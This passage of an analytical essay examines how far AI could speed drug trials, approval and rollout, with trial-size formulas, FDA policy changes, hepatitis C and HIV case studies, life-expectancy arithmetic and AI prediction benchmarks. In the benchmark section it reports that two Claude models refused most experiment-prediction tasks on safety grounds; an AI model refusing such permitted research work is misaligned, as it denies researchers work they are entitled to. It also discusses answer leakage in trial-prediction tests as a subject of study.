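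The researchers work for Takeda and for the company that sells the system, and nobody timed the human writers. An expert scored the drafts at 70% and 78%. The drafts were several times too long, underemphasized important toxicology findings and contained some wrong numbers. But the system used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now far out of date, so a current model would probably do better.

A saving of 97 hours is about two and a half weeks of one writer's time, or roughly half a percent of the 100 months. If AI could write every trial report instantly, a company would save at most a month or two after each trial. McKinsey also estimates, according to PharmaSource, that AI agents could build a trial's database in under two weeks instead of two or three months. But companies can build the database while they negotiate with hospitals, so the trial might not start any earlier. According to one analysis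 that OpenAI cites, AI tools could save over 20% of clinical time in total, or about a year and a half. Faster paperwork alone could not save that much, so the tools would also have to speed up recruitment or planning.

Simulated patients could help with recruitment. A model trained on earlier patients predicts how each volunteer would do on a placebo, and researchers adjust the results for those predictions. This removes some of the random variation between people, so the trial needs fewer of them:

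volunteers needed = usual number × (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the predicted and actual outcomes. If r is 0.5, the trial needs 25% fewer people, which would cut 16 months of recruitment to 12. The European Medicines Agency endorsed a method of this kind in 2022. Volunteers still need the full course of treatment. A completely simulated trial would save that time too, but the model would have to predict accurately what an untested drug does in people, which is what the trial is meant to measure.

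AI might save more time by preventing trials that would fail. According to the conference summary *Closing the Loop on Biology*, Aviv Regev of the drug company Genentech has said that AI analysis of more than 2,000 eye scans would have predicted a Phase III failure from the Phase II data. Such a warning is easier to find once the outcome is known, but if the method works in advance, each correct warning could save several years of work.

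### Why better drugs make shorter trials

In many Phase III trials, researchers count events such as heart attacks, relapses or deaths, and continue until they have enough to tell the two groups apart. The number they need depends on how much the drug lowers the risk:

events needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ [ln(hazard ratio)]²

The hazard ratio is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group, so a 25% cut gives 0.75. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a 25% cut:

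4 × 7.84 ÷ 0.083 ≈ 380

| Cut in risk | Events needed | Follow-up at 100 events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,800 | 28 years |
| 25% | 380 | 3.8 years |
| 50% | 65 | 8 months |
| 75% | 16 | 2 months |

A trial of a drug that cuts the risk by half needs only about a sixth as much follow-up as a trial of one that cuts it by a quarter, because a large difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, even with few events.

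The calculation assumes two groups of equal size, with all volunteers enrolled at the start. It also assumes 100 events a year whatever the drug does, but a better drug prevents more events, so the trial would take about 9 months rather than 8. A more important assumption is that the drug works from the first day. If it does nothing for a year and then halves the risk, the trial would take about 26 months.

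New drugs also have to compete with old ones. Suppose an existing drug halves the risk of a heart attack, and a new one cuts it by 62.5%. The new drug lowers the remaining risk by only a quarter, so a direct comparison still requires 380 events.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that better drugs could shorten trials to about a year. Teslo, replying in an essay for Asimov Press, argues that he confuses the chance that a drug works with the time it takes to prove it, since even a company that is almost certain of its drug has to find hospitals and enrol patients. She thinks that AI can help with site selection, patient matching and paperwork, but that large savings will require changes to the rules and to how companies run trials.

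Teslo is right that a higher chance of success does not reduce the number of events a trial needs. A larger effect does reduce it, and she acknowledges in a footnote that researchers sometimes stop a trial early because the benefit is overwhelming. Amodei's argument therefore depends on AI producing drugs that are both more likely to work and much more effective. So far there is little sign of much more effective drugs, even from zasocitinib.

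A reader replying on Asimov Press objects that Teslo has the wrong kind of AI in mind. The reader argues that an AI as capable as the best researchers might invent accurate simulations or test drugs on laboratory-grown organs, and that if every patient in a trial were healthy within months, nobody would insist on 15 years of further study. Something similar has happened with hepatitis C. In the main trials of the drug Harvoni, which the FDA approved in 2014, well over 90% of patients had no detectable virus 12 weeks after finishing treatment, which usually lasted 12 weeks. But this argument applies only to people who are already ill, not to healthy people who take a drug to prevent a disease.

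### The COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known example of fast trials. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna's first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial on 27 July, and the FDA authorised their vaccine for emergency use on 11 December. Several things made this possible:

- Researchers already knew which viral protein to target, thanks to work on earlier coronaviruses, and had been developing mRNA technology for decades.
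- Governments paid much of the cost or ordered doses in advance. Companies could overlap the phases and start manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked.
- Volunteers and infections were both plentiful. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people and soon had 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 of them in the placebo group.
- Regulators reviewed data as they arrived and accepted short follow-up because of the emergency. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine did not receive full US approval until August 2021.

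AI can't make an infection common, but it could reduce the risk of overlapping trial phases. About 28.9% of ordinary drugs pass Phase II, so a company that prepares for Phase III before the results arrive will waste that work about seven times in ten. If AI raised the pass rate to 80%, the work would be wasted two times in ten, and more companies might take the risk.

By November 2020, the wait for safety data was delaying the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine. The companies reported strong results on 9 November, but the FDA also wanted at least two months of follow-up after the final dose for half of the volunteers. They applied on 20 November, once they had that follow-up data.

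Safety requirements set a minimum size and length for trials of other drugs too. If none of n treated patients has a side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 3 in n people. If none of 500 treated patients has a serious side effect, it could still affect about 1 in 170. For drugs that people will take for years, international guidelines suggest treating about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. A trial might show the benefit of a very effective drug in two months, but the company would still need the year of safety data.

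Some harms appear only after approval, even when trials are careful. Doctors recognised the rare clotting disorder linked to AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine only after millions of people had received it. AI could monitor health records for such harms, and regulators might then accept shorter trials for serious diseases. But if a harm takes five years to develop, AI could not detect it in the first year.

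### How the minimum differs between diseases

The next table gives rough estimates for the main trial of a very effective treatment. They leave out set-up and review.

| Condition | What researchers wait for | Main trial today | Possible minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection during an epidemic (vaccine) | Infections | About 4 months for COVID-19 | 3 to 4 months |
| Advanced cancer | Tumour growth or death | Often 2 to 4 years | 6 to 12 months |
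| Depression | Change in symptoms | 1 to 2 years, including recruitment | 1 year, for safety data |
| Osteoporosis | Fractures | 3 to 5 years | About 2 years, if bone density can replace fractures |
| Alzheimer's prevention | Loss of memory | 4 to 5 years per person, plus recruitment | 3 years or more |

Osteoporosis trials can take years to record enough fractures. If 1% of untreated patients have the relevant fracture each year, a 10,000-person trial of a drug that prevents a quarter of fractures will record about 88 a year. At that rate, it takes more than four years to reach the 380 required by the event formula. A trial of a drug that halved the risk could in theory finish in under a year, but bone takes time to strengthen, and the new drug would probably have to beat existing ones.

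Alzheimer's prevention trials are even harder to shorten. The A4 trial gave the antibody solanezumab or a placebo to 1,169 older people who had amyloid in their brains but no symptoms. Recruitment began in 2014 and took more than three years, and each person's treatment lasted about four and a half years. In 2023, nine years after recruitment began, the researchers announced that the drug had not slowed mental decline. Blood tests that detect amyloid could now make recruitment much quicker, but participants would still need years of treatment.

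Most antidepressant trials treat each patient for only six to eight weeks, but the results are noisy because many people improve on a placebo and researchers rely on questionnaires and interviews. The FDA judged only 38 of 74 antidepressant trials clearly positive, though it eventually approved all the drugs tested. A trial needs about 350 patients to detect the modest effect of an ordinary antidepressant, but only about 90 if the effect is twice as large. A more effective drug would therefore shorten recruitment, but each patient would still need several weeks of treatment. Mental illnesses also tend to return, so doctors need longer studies to learn whether a patient is cured or only temporarily better.

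### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement, such as tumour size or a blood marker, that a trial uses in place of survival or health. Surrogate endpoints could shorten trials for diseases that progress slowly more than any other change, provided that improving the measurement also helps patients.

HIV drugs are a success story for faster approval. In the mid-1990s the FDA began to approve them because they reduced the amount of virus in the blood and raised the number of immune cells, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer. It approved indinavir on this basis in March 1996, only 42 days after the application. A trial with 1,156 patients then confirmed that adding indinavir to two older drugs halved the risk of AIDS or death, and the researchers stopped the trial early, in 1997.

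Heart-rhythm drugs show what can go wrong. People with extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, saved lives. They suppressed the beats, but over an average of ten months 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

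HIV causes AIDS, so removing the virus removes the cause. The extra heartbeats were largely a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs had dangerous effects of their own. AI is good at finding measurements that predict who will become ill, but the extra heartbeats predicted who would die and were still a poor surrogate. To trust a surrogate, researchers have to know that changing it improves patients' health, and learning this usually takes trials of several drugs.

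Proving that a surrogate is valid can be slow even when the science is good. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get bone density recognised as a surrogate for fractures. Teslo blames scattered trial data, a lack of funding and a long, opaque regulatory process. Any company can use a surrogate once regulators accept it, so no single company has much reason to pay for the work. AI could analyse the combined data quickly, but the companies that own it would first have to share it.

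Shortening trials would bring large rewards. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. About 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on short-term surrogates, compared with about half for solid tumours. The researchers estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%.

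Another reader warned in reply to Teslo's essay that companies would exploit poor surrogate endpoints to sell drugs that don't work. A further reply was that some ineffective drugs are acceptable if it means getting more good ones. That may be reasonable for a fatal disease with no treatment, especially if the company has to finish a survival trial after approval. It is harder to defend for a preventive drug that millions of healthy people would take for decades.

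### Reviews finished in weeks

In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher programme to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two months for drugs that serve national priorities, such as new treatments for serious diseases or lower prices. It approved Johnson & Johnson's blood-cancer drug Tecvayli in 55 days, one of the quickest approvals under the programme. The agency has awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*.

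These cases show that the FDA can review at least some applications in weeks, as it did with indinavir 30 years ago. But eight months is only 8% of the time between the first human trial and approval. Faster review also has drawbacks. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's office for new drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA: Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*. *FDA Shows Caution, Delays Trump-Backed Fast-Track Drugs Over Risks* (Singh, 2026) reports that the agency delayed several voucher reviews after its scientists raised concerns about safety, efficacy and trial data.

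The voucher programme may not last. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved it. HHS denies this, but the FDA has awarded no new vouchers since May, when Marty Makary, the commissioner who started the programme, left. The FDA also has more than 1,000 open jobs after losing many staff in 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). AI could take over some of the reading and checking of applications, and the FDA began using it in reviews in May 2025. But if AI also led to many more applications, reviews could still become slower.

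### Other rule changes in 2025 and 2026

| Change | Date | Possible saving | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer animal tests and less manufacturing data before Phase I | December 2025 to June 2026 | 6 to 12 months | Some advice published, some still in draft |
| Results sent to the FDA in real time | April 2026 | Part of the gap between phases | Early pilots |
| Outside institutions help review first human trials | June 2026 | Part of the same 6 to 12 months | Proposed pilot |
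| One main trial instead of two as the default | June 2026 | Mostly patients and money | Draft |

Congress is also considering a faster, optional route to Phase I trials, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). Most of these changes would bring forward the first test in people, which helps show whether an idea works, but would do little to shorten Phase III. Policy can also reverse quickly. In July 2026 the FDA's acting head said that certain policies Makary had announced in journal articles were not official, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*.

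More than half of the drugs approved in 2020 already relied on a single main trial, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, so the change to one trial is smaller than it sounds. Companies can also run two trials at the same time, so dropping one may not finish testing sooner. It would free volunteers for other drugs but weaken protection against chance results. A useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the usual threshold, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. The FDA therefore wants other evidence to support the single trial, such as results from similar drugs, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). In the same draft, the FDA prefers direct measures of patients' health to surrogates where feasible, which could make trials longer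 for slow diseases.

In another part of the draft, which could matter more for AI, the FDA proposes to adjust the strength of statistical evidence it requires according to how likely the drug was to work before the trial. If only 10 of every 100 drugs tested work, eight of them will pass a typical trial along with about two useless ones, so about a fifth of the drugs that pass will be useless. If 80 work, 64 of them will pass along with, on average, half a useless one. Regulators could then double the permitted chance of a false positive and still approve very few useless drugs. That would reduce the number of events needed to detect a 25% cut in risk from 380 to about 300, which saves almost ten months at 100 events a year.

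Reliable predictions from AI could shorten trials even if the drugs were no more effective than today's. But regulators would first need good evidence that the predictions were right, and AI-discovered drugs still fail in Phase II about as often as other drugs.

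## From approval to fewer deaths and longer lives

Hepatitis C, a virus that slowly scars the liver, became curable with a few months of pills in 2013 and 2014. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in its *Global Hepatitis Report 2026* that about 47 million people still had it ten years later, and that about 240,000 died of it in 2024. Even a very effective drug can't help people who don't know they are ill or can't reach a clinic.

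### Hepatitis C after the cure

The FDA approved sofosbuvir, the first of the new drugs, in December 2013. The following October it approved Harvoni, a daily pill that combines sofosbuvir with a second drug. In the United States a 12-week course of sofosbuvir cost $84,000, and at first many insurers paid only for patients whose livers were already badly damaged. Some poorer countries paid far less. Egypt, which had one of the world's highest infection rates, negotiated a price of about $900 a course in 2014, and generic versions later lowered the price there to less than $100.

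WHO puts the cure rate at 95%, but only 20% of the people eligible for treatment have received it since 2015. Between 2015 and 2024, new infections fell by 8% and deaths fell by 12%. The target for new infections is an 80% fall by 2030. The fall in deaths is uncertain, because the 95% range for deaths in 2024 runs from 160,000 to 370,000.

A rough calculation shows why progress is so slow. If the 47 million are the 80% who have not had the drugs, about 12 million people have had them, or 1.3 million a year:

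cures per year ≈ 1.3 million × 0.95 ≈ 1.2 million

Each year, 0.9 million people catch the virus, which offsets three out of four cures. The net effect is that the number of infected people falls by about 300,000 a year, or less than 1%.

Price no longer explains most of this. Hepatitis C often causes no symptoms for decades, so people have little reason to get tested. In 2024, 11 million people had been diagnosed but were not being treated, and most of the other 36 million probably did not know they were infected. Cured patients can also catch the virus again, because the drugs don't make them immune. People who inject drugs account for about 44% of new infections. Clean needles would protect many of them, but health services hand out an average of 35 needles and syringes per person a year, compared with WHO's target of 300.

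Egypt did much better with the same pills. Between October 2018 and April 2019, health workers there tested about 50 million people, and the government gave free treatment to those who were infected. Finding and curing one patient cost roughly $130. WHO names Egypt among the countries whose progress shows that elimination is possible.

### Faster and slower rollouts

The COVID-19 vaccines, which companies tested unusually quickly, reached people faster than any earlier medical product. Regulators authorised the first ones in December 2020, and by the end of 2021 about half of the world's people had received a full initial course. People didn't need a diagnosis to get vaccinated, and governments paid for the doses. But in low-income countries, fewer than one person in ten had received a single dose by then, partly because rich countries had bought most of the early supply.

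HIV treatment spread more slowly but more widely in poor countries. Effective drug combinations arrived in 1996, at more than $10,000 per patient per year, and in 2000 fewer than a million people were taking them. Generic competition then cut the price to under $100, and donors paid for much of the treatment in Africa. By 2024 about 31.6 million people were on treatment, or 77% of people with the virus. *Mortality transition over a quarter century in rural South Africa* illustrates the benefit in one rural district. In 2004–2007, around the time South Africa's public treatment programme began, HIV and tuberculosis together reduced life expectancy at age 15 by 10 years for boys and 14.7 years for girls. By 2017–2018 the loss was about 3 years for each.

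Prevention can take even longer to reduce deaths. An effective hepatitis B vaccine has existed for decades, but deaths from the disease rose by 17% between 2015 and 2024, to 1.1 million a year. Many of the people now dying caught the virus as babies, before the vaccine reached them. The vaccine is working among children, and only 0.6% of them now have a lasting infection, but the fall in deaths will come when they reach middle age. It will come last in WHO's African Region, because only 17% of newborns there got the first dose on time in 2024.

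Other obstacles depend on the product:

- **Manufacturing.** Demand for the new weight-loss drugs exceeded supply in the United States for more than two years, even though patients there could pay.
- **An existing route to patients.** Metaculus' forecasters expect 226 million people to have had the tuberculosis vaccine MTBVAC by 2040, more than the 168 million they expect for M72, although they doubt that MTBVAC will work in adults. It could replace the old vaccine that about 100 million babies already get each year, while most countries have no routine way to vaccinate adults against tuberculosis.
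- **Refusal.** Two doses of measles vaccine prevent about 97% of cases. The United States eliminated the disease in 2000 but had more than 2,000 cases in 2025, mostly in unvaccinated people.

Cost could become a problem even in rich countries. *The price of curing cancer* (Gandjour, 2021) calculates what Germany would pay for a complete cure if each added year of life cost about €101,000, as it does with today's cancer drugs. Health spending would roughly triple. The drugs would cost about €700,000 per patient even if cheap copies eventually appeared. Gandjour meant this as a thought experiment about current prices. A single drug that cured everyone could cost far less per patient, because the company would spread its research costs over many more people.

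### Whether AI could speed up delivery

The slow spread of the hepatitis C cure fits an argument that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think slow human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. They wrote the essay to announce a research organisation that studies such bottlenecks, so they have some stake in the idea.

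Some people claim that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and others answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues, who use medicine as one of their examples, agree with the second group that trials are the bottleneck but think it gives up too early. They ask whether testing could be faster, for instance through computer simulation or different regulatory institutions. The same question applies to delivery, where hospitals and health ministries would have to change how they work.

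Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI spreads slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

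Amodei is more optimistic about medicine than about other technologies. In his 2024 essay he wrote that drugs are hard to develop but people generally use them once they exist. Hepatitis C drugs are a clear counterexample, at least outside the few countries that made a serious effort. He was less confident about poor countries, which he discussed at length. He thought it would be harder for AI to fix poverty than to invent technology, because corruption, weak institutions and mistrust of treatment get in the way.

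Still, he argued that AI could speed up delivery. Campaigns against smallpox, polio and guinea worm relied on planning and logistics, which a very capable AI might do better than people. AI could also invent products that are easier to deliver, such as a malaria vaccine that needs only one dose. He guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He expects the discoveries themselves in the same period, so new treatments would have to spread almost as soon as they existed.

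For hepatitis C, AI could search medical records for people at risk and do much of the paperwork that delays treatment for diagnosed patients. This would help most where there are good records, which the poorest places rarely have. AI could not make a government pay for needle programs that voters oppose. Egypt's campaign suggests that a determined government can move very fast with ordinary technology, so AI may matter most for governments that want to act but lack the staff.

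Economic growth would also help, since richer countries can afford more clinics. Amodei described a "dream scenario" in which AI raises growth in developing countries to 20% a year. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa, which he put at about $2,000, would then reach roughly China's level within a decade:

$2,000 × 1.20<sup>10</sup> ≈ $12,400

LEAP's experts expect much less. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if AI progress is rapid, their median forecast for growth in emerging and developing economies in 2050 is close to 6%. At that rate, reaching $12,400 would take about 31 years, and longer once population growth is included. Some panellists feared that AI would move factory work back to rich countries, closing off the usual route out of poverty.

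### What a cure for cancer would add to life expectancy

Even a cure that reached everyone immediately would lengthen the average life less than many people expect. Gandjour estimates that eliminating cancer would raise German life expectancy at birth by 3.25 years. The calculation uses a life table, which follows an imaginary group of newborns through life:

1. Start with the current risk of dying at each age.
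2. Subtract the risk of dying from cancer, and leave all other risks unchanged.
3. Work out how many of 100,000 newborns would still be alive at each birthday.
4. Add up all the years they live, divide by 100,000 and compare the result with today's life expectancy.

About a quarter of Germans die of cancer, so the average gain for each person saved is about 13 years:

0.25 × 13 years ≈ 3.25 years

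Thirteen extra years is a great deal for a patient, but the population's average rises by only a quarter of that because three-quarters of people would have died of something other than cancer. Patients gain 13 years rather than 40 because most of them are old and soon face heart disease, stroke or dementia.

Estimates for other countries are similar. Gandjour cites gains of 3.6 to 4.1 years for the Netherlands and 2 to 3 for the United States. Eliminating heart disease would have added a similar amount, almost 4 years, according to the CDC's *United States Life Tables Eliminating Certain Causes of Death, 1999–2001* (2013), which put Americans' chance of dying from it at 31%. *Global patterns and trends in cancer-related premature death* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) covers only cancer deaths between the ages of 30 and 69, about half of all cancer deaths. Preventing all of them would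 add 1.16 years to life expectancy worldwide. It would add 1.44 years in the most developed countries but only 0.76 in the least developed, where people are more likely to die of other causes first.

These figures leave out the years of illness that a cure would also prevent.

### Why the gains stay small

There is a simple way to estimate the effect of any cure. An adult's risk of dying in a given year doubles roughly every eight years of age. Halving everyone's risk therefore gives each person the risk of someone eight years younger, and adds about eight years to life expectancy. In general:

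years gained ≈ 8 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ share of the risk that remains)

If cancer causes a quarter of deaths at every age, removing it leaves 75% of the risk of death. The formula then gives a gain of 3.3 years, very close to Gandjour's figure. The table starts from the US life expectancy of 79.

| Cut in the risk of death at every age | Years gained | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (roughly, no more cancer) | 3 | 82 |
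| 50% | 8 | 87 |
| 75% | 16 | 95 |
| 90% | 27 | 106 |
| 99% | 53 | 132 |
| 99.8% | 72 | 151 |

The third row matches the life expectancy of 95 years that LEAP's experts forecast for 2100 if AI progress is rapid. Reaching that figure would require death rates at every age to fall by about three-quarters from today's levels, even though the forecast looked modest next to Amodei's.

Curing several diseases together would also add more years of life than the sum of the gains from curing each one alone. *Association of Major Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases and Life Expectancy in China, 2019* estimates the gain from removing each of four causes of death on its own: 8.1 years for heart disease and stroke, 2.7 for cancer, 0.9 for lung disease and 0.2 for diabetes. These add up to about 12 years, on top of a life expectancy of 79. The gain from removing all four would be larger, because a person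 saved from a heart attack could no longer die of cancer a few years later. Ending several major diseases at once, as Amodei predicts, could plausibly take average life expectancy past 90, and perhaps to 100.

Wider use of existing medicine might achieve part of this. In 2014 the richest 1% of Americans already lived to an average of 89 (women) and 87 (men), according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article from a non-profit that promotes longevity research. Some of their advantage comes from safer and easier lives, and poor health can make people poor, so better care would not give everyone the same lifespan. But the gap between the richest 1% and the average is larger than the gain from curing either cancer or heart disease alone.

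### Living to 150

In his 2024 essay, Amodei goes beyond ending diseases and suggests that the human lifespan could double to about 150. His main argument is that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so a century of progress squeezed into a decade might double it again. He later repeated the idea at the World Economic Forum in Davos, calling a doubling "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

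The life table shows why the 20th century's gains in life expectancy are a poor guide to future gains. Much of the increase came from saving children. If a quarter of children die very young and medicine saves them all, each gains perhaps 60 years, and life expectancy rises by 15 years. Rich countries can't repeat this, because hardly any of their children now die. Saving an 80-year-old from one disease adds only a few years to that person's life. To raise life expectancy to 150 by curing diseases, medicine would have to prevent about 499 of every 500 deaths at each age, including deaths from accidents.

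Slowing ageing would work differently, because it would delay nearly all diseases of old age at once. If people's bodies aged by only six months each year from the age of 30, life expectancy would be about 112, assuming the same eight-year doubling. For it to reach 150, people would have to age at less than a third of the normal speed.

Amodei accepts that doubling the human lifespan would require slowing ageing, and that this is a different task from preventing early deaths. He trusts the long-run trend anyway, because he thinks scientists would probably find a way to continue it. He also notes that some drugs increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles show that a long life is biologically possible, but they evolved theirs over millions of years. Even if the rat results applied fully to people, a 50% increase would raise a lifespan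 of 79 years to about 119.

### The 2024 analysis by Olshansky and colleagues

S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois Chicago, predicted in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow even if medicine advanced faster. In 2024 he and his colleagues checked this prediction against death records from 1990 to 2019 for the eight countries where people live longest, plus Hong Kong and the United States. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, they found that life expectancy in rich countries had risen by about three years per decade for most of the 20th century, but that since 1990 the rise had slowed almost everywhere except Hong Kong and South Korea.

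Olshansky compares the problem to the arcade game Whac-a-Mole, in which another mole pops up each time the player hits one. Even in Hong Kong, the researchers expect only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. They calculated how much the risk of death would have to fall to add a year to life expectancy. For men, raising it from 82 to 83 years takes a 9.5% cut, close to the 8% that the eight-year rule implies. For women, raising it from 88 to 89 takes a 20.3% cut, so the rule and the table based on it are probably too optimistic when life expectancy is already high. A life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most of today's major causes of death.

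The researchers concluded that radical life extension, meaning a return to gaining about three years of life expectancy per decade, is implausible this century unless scientists can slow ageing. Several specialists accepted the data but objected to the emphasis. William Mair, who studies ageing at Harvard, said that nobody tried to slow ageing across a population between 1990 and 2019, so records from those years can't show whether it is possible (*Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now*, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024). He worries that the paper will discourage funding for ambitious research. Aubrey de Grey, who runs a foundation devoted to ending ageing, complained that the paper's title calls breakthroughs implausible but its text gives no reason to think so.

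This criticism seems fair, though the paper says its limits "are not brick walls". Olshansky's analysis is strong evidence that curing one disease after another will not get people to 150, but weak evidence about what powerful AI might discover. The main facts on that question are that scientists can slow ageing in worms, flies and mice, for example by feeding them less, and that nobody has yet shown the same in people. *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (Blagosklonny, 2021) argued that drugs such as rapamycin could raise the maximum human lifespan as they do in animals. Only a very long trial, or a reliable early measure of ageing, could confirm this.

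The biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already alive would reach 150. He says the new analysis doesn't change his mind, because both men assumed from the start that Austad could win only with a breakthrough against ageing, probably by the middle of the century.

Amodei concedes that even if scientists doubled the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, they might not know it by then. Official life expectancy normally combines the death rates of people of every age in a single year, one of two methods the CDC (2026) distinguishes. Nobody has lived past 122, so statisticians have no death rates for people of 130 or 140. Someone aged 80 in 2036 would not turn 150 until 2106.

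## What evidence would separate a fast path from a slow one

Some evidence about these forecasts will be available before 2036, and long before 2106. Many of the steps that come before a fall in deaths would go differently on the fast and slow paths, and new figures on some of them come out every few months. But an observation helps to separate the paths only if it is much more likely on one than on the other.

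### How far one result should move a forecast

Suppose someone gives the fast path a 20% chance, then learns that AI-discovered drugs have passed Phase II at well above the ordinary rate across several dozen trials. She thinks this result had a 60% chance of happening on the fast path and a 15% chance on the slow one. (All three numbers are invented for illustration.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives her new figure:

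(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.12 ÷ 0.24 = 50%

Her estimate rises because the result was four times as likely on the fast path as on the slow one. If she had given it a 60% chance on either path, her estimate would have stayed at 20%, however much attention the news received.

She also has to let the opposite result count. If the drugs do no better than others, her estimate should fall:

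(0.20 × 0.40) ÷ (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.85) ≈ 11%

A second, independent and equally strong success would raise her estimate from 50% to 80%. But medical results are often related, so three successes for drugs that block the same protein are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

The dates given here test the forecast in Amodei's investor video, which amounts to the fast path with powerful AI arriving by about 2027. If powerful AI arrives in 2030, the same signs should appear about three years later. To avoid pushing the deadline back indefinitely, forecasters could say now what AI must do for the ten-year period to begin, such as running a six-month research project without help.

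### Predicting results before anyone publishes them

A virtual biologist would save the most time if it could predict which experiments would work. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tested this ability in 12 leading AI models. They described real experiments, such as measuring how strongly a set of antibody variants binds to a virus protein, and asked the models to rank the variants by outcome. Each model had up to eight hours, internet access and a powerful chip for running simulations. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing averages 0. The best model scored 0.478 on 100 tasks built from recent papers.

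Letting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra work almost five times as long did not measurably improve its score. The models' rankings also matched one another (0.52) better than they matched the measurements (0.33), which means that many copies of an AI would often make the same mistake. Both findings are weak evidence against the idea that more machine thinking can replace experiments, at least at today's level of ability.

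The 16 tasks that use unpublished experiments are the most trustworthy, because an AI might find published answers online despite the safeguards. On these, 12 of the 13 set-ups the team tried did better than chance. The team chose many of the public tasks partly because they were hard for GPT-6 Astra, so typical experiments may be easier to predict. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the strongest models, refused most of the tasks on safety grounds, so their scores cover fewer experiments.

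*SciPredict* (2026), a similar test with 405 tasks, reports that some leading models beat human performance but were far too inaccurate to guide experiments reliably. Scientists don't rely on their own guesses either, so beating those guesses is a poor threshold for the fast path.

Predicting clinical trials is closer to what matters for patients, but it is easy to overestimate how well AI models do it. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models whether Phase III cancer trials would run to completion. Each model's score was how often it rated a completed trial as more likely to finish than one that stopped early, so guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.92 on 675 past trials. However, when a trial stops early, the public registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who enrolled, which reveals the outcome. The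 models could also often identify a trial from its design alone, and may have remembered how it ended. On 136 trials whose final status first appeared in December 2025 or later, Claude's score fell to 0.72 and the weakest model's to 0.57.

Completing a trial is also different from showing that a drug works. Lack of benefit was a stated reason for only 16% of the stopped trials in Fezzi's data, and more had trouble finding patients.

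*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a better test, a contest that runs four times a year and accepts predictions only before a trial's results are public. The team first tried it on older models, using trials that reported after August 2025. The best model correctly predicted whether a treatment significantly beat its comparator about 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a simple neural network and 50% for guessing. Older statistical methods did better than every language model at predicting whether a trial met a particular goal. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 80% on such questions in an earlier set, whose results it could have seen in training, but only 58% on the later set.

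An accuracy of 74% would be extremely valuable if it held for new drugs entering Phase II. Suppose the AI correctly identified 74% of the drugs that would pass and 74% of those that would fail. If a company then tested only the drugs the AI favoured, the share that passed would be:

(0.74 × 0.289) ÷ (0.74 × 0.289 + 0.26 × 0.711) ≈ 54%

That is almost twice the ordinary rate of 28.9%. But the contest probably includes many trials of drugs already on the market, whose results are easier to guess. Companies also use much of the same information already when they choose what to test. A high score would be strong evidence for the fast path only if it came from trials of untested drugs and the AI added something to the companies' own judgement.

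Liu expects AI to get good at designing molecules first, then at predicting which are toxic, and last at predicting which help patients. He argues that the data for the last task barely exist, because researchers have to run trials to produce them. Progress on the first two tasks is likely on either path. If AI became good at the third by 2028, that would surprise the sceptics and be strong evidence for the fast path.

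### The pace of trials

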